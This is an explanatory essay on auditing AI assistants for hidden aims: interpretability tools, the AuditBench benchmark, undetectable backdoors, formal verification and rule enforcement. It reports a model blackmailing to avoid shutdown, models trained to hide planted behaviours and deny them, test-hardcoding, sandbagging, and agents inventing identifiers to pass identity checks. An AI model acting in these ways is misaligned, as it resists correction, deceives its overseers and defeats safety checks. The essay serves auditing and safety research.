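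Such a list is useful when a few documents account for most of an answer, as when a model repeats an odd claim from one website. It's much less useful for explaining a preference. If 50,000 travel articles each nudged the model towards the partner airline, removing any one of them would make no difference Ana could notice, and the articles at the top of the list would be arbitrary. The auditor would also need both the weights and the data, so in practice only the developer can do this well.

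The most prominent recent attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its training data pointed to a kind of text rather than particular documents. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. In some scenarios, it resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's researchers at first suspected that later training had rewarded this behaviour. They now believe it came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about 'Evil AI' behind Claude's blackmail threats*.

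Anthropic reports that it has since eliminated the blackmail. Training on examples of safe behaviour had only a small effect. Examples worked better when they gave admirable reasons for behaving safely, or showed the assistant giving principled advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These results are good evidence about how to stop the blackmail but weaker evidence about what caused it, because new examples could stop it wherever the tendency came from.

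### What the tools for looking inside return

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list at every layer of the network. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a page of text produces several hundred million activations. Interpretability researchers have built several tools to extract readable information from them.

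A **probe** is a small formula that tests a model's activations for one thing. To build one for Ana, an auditor could record activations from a copy of the assistant with secret instructions to favour the partner, and from another with neutral instructions. A computer then finds weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive for activations x from the biased copy and negative for the rest. With only two activations per token, the answer might be w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A reading of (3, 1) would score 4 and be flagged, while (1, 2) would score −1 and would not.

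The probe returns a score for each token and takes little enough compute to run all the time. However, it detects only what the auditor thought to look for. It may also have learned to detect something else, such as the difference in wording between the two sets of instructions. Even a correct score shows only that information about the partner is present in the network, and the model might not be using it.

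A **sparse autoencoder** doesn't need a question in advance. It's a second network, which learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training forces nearly all the f's to be zero for any one token. A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a label. For the word "flight" in Ana's request, the tool might return "air travel", "prices" and, more interestingly, "advertising". The labels are guesses, though, and the sum is only approximate, so an aim could be in the part that the autoencoder leaves out.

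An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. For example, it might answer, "the assistant is thinking about a sponsor". This output is the easiest to read, but the auditor has to trust a second language model, which can give a different answer each time.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and see how its behavior changes, which they call steering. They might subtract the activations for a dishonest reply from those for an honest one, then add the difference, called the honesty direction, to the model's activations as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* applies this method to the Llama model that risky financial advice had corrupted. Steering cut its misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending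 on the version. The researchers had taken the honesty direction from the model before the bad training, so that training had apparently left the model's representation of honesty in place.

### AuditBench

To find out whether these tools help an auditor, researchers need models whose hidden aims they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) provides 56 of them. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. These include secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, flattering every user, trying to make users emotionally attached to the assistant, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

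The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it, such as reports of imaginary tests of PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two levels of secrecy training.

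An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools, or 896 runs per set. These were some of the results:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
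|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the network's internals. In text completion, the investigator removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. This may work because the training against confessions had mostly taught the model what not to admit while answering as an assistant. The helper model supplies up to 100 varied openings at a time. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5% to 35.0%), partly because the investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered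 it.

Text completion worked mostly on the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own secret will readily produce similar text. No provider would train Ana's assistant on such reports. A bias towards a partner airline would more likely come from examples or rewards, and the results for models trained in those ways are much worse. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training, the investigator's average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

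The internal tools helped most where the task was already easiest, on models trained on documents with the milder secrecy training. There they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with the same secrecy training. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Tools that look inside the model could make a large difference in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

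No internal tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The investigator found this bias in 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. An auditor could try the same method on an assistant that might treat some customers worse than others.

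The investigator often failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty made the investigator's results worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that newer ones have overtaken, and a better model might make better use of the same hints.

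### How far the results carry over

An auditor can use these success rates in a rough version of the calculation for clean test records. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 10% chance that Ana's assistant has a hidden aim, then checks all the investigator's guesses and confirms none. If the method finds 58% of such aims and never reports one in a model without any, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the probability falls to about 8%.

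Even this result may overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. The benchmark also allows ten guesses, and in a real audit nobody knows which of the ten is right. Each guess is therefore best treated as a lead that the auditor can follow up with matched pairs of requests.

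Planted aims may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with LoRA, the add-on method from the wolf experiment. For a block of 67 million weights (8,192 by 8,192), their add-on contains about 1 million numbers. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An aim that develops gradually over months of training might be spread much more thinly.

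On the other hand, some planted behaviours may appear so seldom that an investigator can hardly be blamed for missing them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base, Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered base model. Only 7 of the 13 passed, and the researchers' own detection method worked on all 7. AuditBench's headline figures, however, come from the Llama models, whose makers did confirm that each behaved worse than the original.

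Human auditors did better in the one comparable exercise. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that rated it and to conceal this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The exercise covered only one model, and the same people can't repeat it now that they know the answer. Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise that year in which auditors had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and conversation alone wasn't enough.

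Developers already use tools that examine a model's internal activity when they assess new models. This is how Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing so. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made their task much easier than showing that a model has no hidden aim of any kind.

### Whether a search can show that nothing is there

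Optimists about certification can point out that an auditor of a neural network has advantages that someone questioning a human lacks. The model's behavior depends only on its weights, its input, and the random numbers used to pick its words. An auditor can copy the model, run it on the same request a thousand times, and change one activation to see what that affects.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the most encouraging evidence. It found that bad training in four unrelated subjects relied on the same small group of directions in the model's activations, and that these directions existed before the bad training. Blocking them throughout the training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. If most bad behaviour worked this way,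 an auditor could monitor a few directions instead of guessing each possible aim.

I doubt that this would catch the aim Ana most needs to worry about, though.

A model could treat promoting the partner airline as ordinary salesmanship, without the villainy that those directions seem to represent. The same researchers found that editing the weights after the bad training left the tendency in place, so finding the source of a behaviour doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it.

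Every internal tool also depends on the inputs that the auditor tries. Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect in their students came from computation at a single word, the model's name in the opening line. An auditor who recorded activations without that line would have seen little sign of the effect. If Ana's assistant changes its behaviour only for a real card and a fare above $2,000, the auditor has to present both to detect the change.

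An auditor could still support a narrower claim, such as "this assistant does not favour partner airlines when it books flights". One way is to plant a preference for partner airlines in 60 copies of the assistant, mix them with clean copies, and have someone who doesn't know which is which search them all. If the searcher finds 57 of the 60 and flags no clean copies, then finding nothing in the real assistant would lower a 10% suspicion that it has the preference to about 0.6%. That figure assumes that a natural preference is as easy to find as a planted one, which nobody has established. It also covers only one of the aims a provider might have.

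### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A trainer who wants to hide something can make an auditor's job much harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes hidden backdoors that let anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantee approval. The equivalent for Ana would be an airline that adds a few odd characters to its fare page so that her assistant always books with it.

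They proved two theorems about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories:

- If the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient auditor can find even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For two simple kinds of classifier, the backdoor stays hidden even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. No efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from an honest one. This assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard, really are hard for every efficient algorithm.

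"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor, but that doesn't help in practice. In the second theorem, the trainer uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers, so even a perfect reading of the data would not reveal the backdoor.

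Santos-Grueiro's theorem left open the possibility of telling two assistants apart by looking inside them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can also fail for two simple kinds of model, a network with a single hidden layer and an older method, both of which depend on random features. Neither is a language model, and whether a trainer could hide a backdoor as completely in something like GPT-6 Astra remains an open question.

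The theorems also concern deliberate sabotage. A preference that a model learned from travel articles has no secret key protecting it, and ordinary training isn't designed to make it look random. So the results rule out a general method for certifying models from untrusted trainers, but they give little indication of how hard it is to find an aim that arose by accident.

A defender may be able to block a backdoor's effects without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the key holder's small changes. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are, and a trainer who knows about the noise can plan for it. A little further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive it. They also consider making the trainer prove that it ran an agreed training program with honestly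 generated random numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it would do little for Ana, because her provider or its supplier designs the training program as well as running it.

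## Proving statements about the model itself

An auditor who tests an assistant or searches its activations learns only about the inputs somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody thought of, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical formula.

### A proof about two units

Suppose a tiny network decides how much extra Ana's assistant will pay for a faster flight. Its input x is the number of hours saved, from 0 to 4. It has two units of a very common kind called a ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero:

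h₁ = max(0, 40x)

h₂ = max(0, 40x − 80)

The network will pay up to y = h₁ − h₂ dollars. Ana wants to be sure that y never exceeds 100. A tester who tried x = 1, 2 and 3 would get $40, $80 and $80, all under $100, but would not have checked the values of x in between.

A verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, might first work out the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ is between 0 and 160 and h₂ is between 0 and 80, so y can't be more than 160 − 0 = 160. This bound is correct but too weak to settle the question, because it pairs the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂, and the two never occur together.

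The verifier then splits the range at x = 2, where the second unit switches on. Up to that point h₂ is zero, so y = 40x, which is at most 80. Beyond it both units are on, and y = 40x − (40x − 80) = 80. So y is at most 80 for every x from 0 to 4, which completes the proof.

The network is still bad for Ana because it would not pay $120 to save her four hours, which are worth $160 to her. She asked for and got a proof that it never overspends, but she didn't ask whether it spends enough.

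### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 statements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The tool uses much more refined forms of bounding and splitting, the two ideas from Ana's example.

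The competition's questions are narrow. One set concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units and five inputs. Many others are about whether tiny changes to an image can change the label a network gives it. The networks closest in design to a language model are two image networks that are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and the question is whether the label can change when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. A language model with 70 billion weights is more than 900,000 times as large. The competition also includes an image network with 138 million weights, but some of the 18 questions about it allow changes to only one pixel, and a network's inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has proved anything about it.

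Another set deals with language, including whether a program recognises that a user is asking if it is a robot. The researchers used a language model to turn each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings and checked whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box.

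Bugs in a verifier can also make its answers wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from the tool that finished fourth overall as incorrect. Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that actually runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real computers round their results. This rarely matters unless an output is very close to the limit.

### Limits on any verifier

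Better engineering will raise these sizes, but some mathematical results limit what any verifier can do.

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose, adapting an example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), that a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and buys a $900 ticket without asking Ana if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Other programs can encode other puzzles in the same way. A procedure that judged all of them correctly could tell whether any given program ever finishes running, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

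A network with a fixed number of units always finishes, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The obstacle is how long verification can take. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete (reported in Großmann, 2026, *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*). Roughly, this means that anyone can check a counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that can always quickly find one or show that none exists. In Ana's network, only one unit could switch on or off, which gave two cases. If 300 units could all switch independently, there would be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

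Proving statements about transformers can be even harder. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind in which each position in the text takes information from exactly one other position, whereas commercial models blend information from many. If such a transformer answers yes or no to each text it reads, deciding whether at least one text would make it answer yes is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers always give the same answers is equally hard.

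A small transformer can count to enormous numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows modestly with a number n, but the shortest text that produces a "yes" has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 6, that is about 18 billion billion symbols. If "yes" meant "buy from the partner airline", a verifier that tried shorter texts first would not find the problem in any practical amount of time.

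### Two theorems from 2026

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) combined several classical results to claim that no procedure for certifying the safety of highly capable AI can be always right, able to certify every safe system, and fast at the same time. If the inputs are unlimited, Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. If the verifier considers only finite machines but has to cover all of them, the obstacle is instead a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, who proved in 1950 that no procedure can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

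The second half of the paper proves that, under certain conditions, no general procedure can tell in advance whether a system that rewrites itself will keep a safety property after its next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of staying safe under the change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and adds that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because the second needs certifying too.

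These are broad conclusions to draw from fairly standard theory. A provider could keep the old version running, try to prove the property for the new one, and switch only if the proof succeeds. This doesn't require a procedure that predicts the effect of every possible change to every possible system. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the changed system would act uncertified until it received a new certificate, but that happens only if the provider switches before proving the property. The theorem does rule out a one-time certificate that covers whatever the assistant may later become.

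Pérez-Acle's theorem, from November 2026, describes a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. For example, Ana's assistant might write a script to watch fares overnight. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for what it permits and another for what it forbids, and each verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Three rules turn out to behave differently:

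| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes, by running it until the action occurs | No |
| What it publishes doesn't depend on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

A finite record of a program's behavior can't show that the program will never do something, because it might do it at the next step. Some programs are still easy to certify as safe, such as one with no purchase command in it. But every reliable rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, fails to certify some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one of them. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A reliable rulebook therefore can't certify it, so the program never performs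 the action and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a program can call the gatekeeper to get its verdict and then do the opposite, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the limit. In a simulation of eight gatekeepers, each tested on a program written to defeat it, only the one that used the whole limit gave the right verdict.

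Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. So the theorem matters most when an owner's assistant, or someone who has hijacked it, is writing programs to get past the gatekeeper.

### How far the replies reach

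Optimists reply that all these results are about procedures that must handle every member of a large class, but Ana needs a proof about only one assistant. Großmann, who thinks alignment can't be solved in general, agrees that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The competition is good evidence for this reply, since the winning tool settled most of the questions despite NP-completeness.

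The reply shows that a proof might exist, but somebody still has to find it, and the statement has to be true. A statement about every input is often false for a large language model. For example, Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary rewording could make a very rare harmful answer common, so no verifier could have proved that the model never gives one.

Another reply is that real systems are finite. Ana's assistant can read only so much text at once, so it will never receive an input of 18 billion billion symbols. Finiteness removes the most extreme cases and, in principle, makes every question about the model decidable, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts for any single finite system. It helps much less in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. Pérez-Acle similarly shows that an always-correct verifier for programs with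 m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case. For only 100 bits, that would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) offer a more constructive reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but propose that developers build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Alignment would then come from the design, so nobody would have to check for it afterwards. They also want a guarantee that the model stops after a finite number of steps.

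Guaranteeing that the assistant stops is easier than finding the aligned operations, because a provider can already cap how many words it writes and how many actions it takes. A language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and it makes no sense to call one multiplication aligned. Larger operations, such as "read the calendar" or "buy a ticket for less than $300", are easier to judge, but safe operations can cause harm when combined. Two $200 tickets are each within a $300 limit on single purchases, but together they cost Ana $400. Reading her calendar and emailing an airline may each be harmless, but an assistant that does both could send the airline her calendar.

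So the method also needs a proof that the property holds for every permitted combination of actions. Such a proof is realistic for an assistant that fills in forms from a short menu of actions. It would be much harder for one that writes free text to strangers, because the harm may come from the content of the text.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

If checking every case takes too long, understanding the network better might provide a shortcut. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, a brute-force proof has to run the model on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million.

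They instead examined how the models worked. Roughly, such a model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by bounding how much attention the smaller numbers receive and how much they can disturb the copying. If both bounds are small enough for some group of lists, the model must be right on every list in that group, so nobody has to run it on each one.

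Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave stronger guarantees. This makes proof a useful test of an explanation, because a wrong account of how a model works won't support a strong guarantee, whereas the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature can be just a plausible guess.

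The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that follow no pattern anyone understands. They may mostly cancel out when the model runs, but someone writing a proof who can't explain them has to assume the worst at every step, and these allowances add up. This was already a serious problem in very small models, so it would probably prevent a useful proof about one with 80 layers. The task was also unusually easy to define, because everyone agrees on what "the largest number" means.

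### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and others proposed a way to get guarantees without having to understand the network. They called it Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the world responds to what the AI does. For Ana it would cover fares, refunds, card payments and how she reacts to messages.
- A safety specification states which results are acceptable in that world model. It might say that the chance of losing more than $300 without her approval must stay below one in a million.
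- A verifier checks a proof that the AI's plan, or the program controlling it, meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier doesn't have to trust the AI or see how it works, as long as the AI supplies a proof along with its plan. Checking the proof can be simple even though finding it may be very hard. Suppose the assistant proposes a long series of bookings and, as evidence that they stay within Ana's approved budget, lists how much remains after each one. The verifier only has to confirm that each booking reduces the remaining amount by at least what it spends, and that the amount never falls below zero.

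Critics mostly criticize the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to base such proofs on, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Großmann makes a related point about alignment in general, that whether an AI's help is safe can depend on facts that nobody knows or that don't exist yet. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve how a protein binds, which looks harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding.

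This objection is strong for an AI that designs drugs or writes persuasive emails. It's weaker where people built the relevant part of the world to follow rules, as they did with a bank's payment system. Ana's case includes both kinds of situation. A world model could describe her card payments very well, but hardly anyone would trust it to predict how her sister will react to a cancelled visit.

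### Why ARIA changed course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the aim was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in applications such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple, who led the programme at first, hoped for the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

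In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to do this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. The £18 million set aside for the training went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

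ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped to show that offering powerful AI only through a gatekeeper would be much safer than offering it as a general chatbot. That plan assumed that the most dangerous systems might never become openly available. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes this assumption as falsified. In it, Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

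ARIA still funds work on world models, specifications and proofs, and wants to verify systems that contain neural networks. But its first target is now the software that AI systems write, such as a firewall with a proof of correctness, and it no longer expects to persuade governments to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. This change doesn't show that the mathematics failed. For Ana, the programme may well make the software around her assistant safer before it produces any proof about the assistant's model.

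### Cheaper proofs and the missing definition

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and write the proofs in a form that a computer can check. A small program called a kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the proof's author doesn't have to be honest or understand the subject. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple points out that a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just those somebody wrote down.

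AI has also made verifiers easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University had Claude write the code for Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that others can check. Nobody would then have to trust a tool's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

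As proofs become easier to produce, people will increasingly be able to prove statements that are true, exact and not too large. Easier proofs won't eliminate the worst cases or make a false statement true. "This assistant shares Ana's values" isn't yet exact enough to prove.

The definition from *Value Alignment Verification*, which limits how much the owner can lose in any state, at least has the right form. But somebody has to specify Ana's reward function R, the states, and what each action leads to. The kernel would accept an AI's valid proof even if R left out her sister or valued her time at its late-night rate of $100 an hour.

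Simpler definitions can go wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose the provider proves that the assistant "never books a flight that Ana rejects", and the formal version counts a flight as rejected only if she presses "No". An assistant that books flights without ever asking her would satisfy the formal version.

Ammann's thesis addresses this problem. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results increasingly depends on the specification and its assumptions, so the programme also funds ways to help people write and inspect them. AI can help with this too, for instance by looking for odd cases that a definition allows. It could show Ana that an assistant that never asks would pass, and she would see at once that this isn't what she meant. But she still has to judge each case herself. She can do that for a one-sentence rule about spending $300, whereas a formula for everything she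 values would apply to countless situations she has never thought about.

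## Proving that actions stay within the owner's rules

A programmer can write a formula for a rule such as "ask me before any purchase above $300", even though nobody can write one for everything Ana values. The provider can then enforce that rule without knowing what the model values. A separate program checks each action the model proposes before it reaches Ana's accounts.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. Protections built this way should work whether the model attempts a forbidden action because of a hostile web page, a mistake or a bad goal.

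Putting the rules in the model's instructions protects the owner much less than enforcing them with program code. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 an airline's rules for handling reservations. In 20% of tasks, it broke at least one rule that a program could have enforced, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%. When program code enforced those rules, the rate fell to zero, because the code rejected every action that broke one.

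### From sentences to a rulebook

Engineers call this approach policy-as-code. ("Policy" here means a rulebook of permissions, not an agent's way of choosing actions.) It takes six steps:

1. List the actions the assistant can take, such as "buy" and "send email", and the facts that come with each, such as the price or the recipient. This is easy if the assistant works through a fixed set of tools. It's hard if it drives a browser, where a click on "Confirm" might buy a ticket or dismiss a cookie notice.
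2. Write the owner's rules as ordinary sentences.
3. Translate them into a formal language. In Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, each rule permits or forbids some kind of request. A "forbid" beats a "permit", and the program refuses anything that no rule permits.
4. Look for contradictions and gaps. Suppose Ana has also told the assistant to rebook cancelled flights immediately, and at 2 a.m. the only seat left costs $450. If the $300 rule is a "forbid", it wins, although nobody decided that it should.
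5. Enforce the rules at a point that every action has to pass.
6. Log each refusal and the rule behind it. If Ana overrules 38 of 40 refusals in a month, her limit is probably too low.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough way to do the fourth step. A reviewer approves the formal version of each sentence separately, and software combines the approved pieces into a ceiling, which is the most the rulebook may allow, and a floor, which is the least it must allow. Ana's ceiling would exclude unapproved purchases above $300, and her floor would include every purchase she has approved. Without a floor, a rulebook that refused everything would pass. A verifier then checks the rulebook against both limits for all possible requests. If the rulebook fails, the verifier produces a request that shows the mistake. A complete proof is practical here because rulebooks are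 far simpler than neural networks.

### Ana's $300 rule

Ana's rule becomes a condition on the record of what the assistant has done:

for every purchase c with price(c) > 300, there is an earlier approval a with item(a) = item(c) and price(a) = price(c).

The checker needs only the record and the proposed purchase. But this version would let one approval cover two purchases of the same ticket, so each approval must count only once. The approval also has to come from Ana's phone, not from a field that the model fills in. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) describes experiments in which models made up user identifiers to get past a required identity check.

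A bigger problem is that two $200 tickets, one to Lisbon and one home, still go through without Ana hearing about the trip. The assistant may mean no harm, since two singles are sometimes cheaper than a return. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an office purchasing agent may spend $100 at a time and $250 a day, and makes three $90 purchases, totaling $270. The paper points out that no improvement to a check on single purchases would catch this, because no single purchase contains the evidence.

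A limit on the total fixes the problem, but it also stops some purchases that Ana wants:

| What the assistant tries to buy | $300 limit on each purchase | $300 limit on any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A $200 ticket to Lisbon and a $200 ticket home | Both go through | The ticket home waits for Ana |
| A $280 fare, then $45 for a bag | Both go through | The bag waits for Ana |
| A $200 ticket and $130 of groceries | Both go through | The groceries wait for Ana |

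If the limit applied to calendar days instead, the assistant could stay within it by buying one ticket at 11:50 p.m. and the other at 12:10 a.m. A limit on each trip would best match what Ana meant, and it wouldn't restrict her grocery purchases. But somebody has to decide which purchases belong to the same trip, and if the model decides, the guarantee depends on the model again.

Enforcing a limit on total spending also requires a record of past purchases. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so other software has to add up Ana's spending and supply the total, and Ana has to trust that software too. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that 28% of 607 written rules for AI agents depended on something that had happened earlier. The total must also include pending payments, or two purchases made at the same moment could each fit under the limit but together exceed it. *AESP* (2026), a design for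 agents that make payments, counts pending payments. It also keeps weekly and monthly totals, which Ana would need as well, since a limit of $300 a day still allows $109,500 a year.

### How often the translation is right

Language models now do much of the translation, though they used to be bad at it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time.

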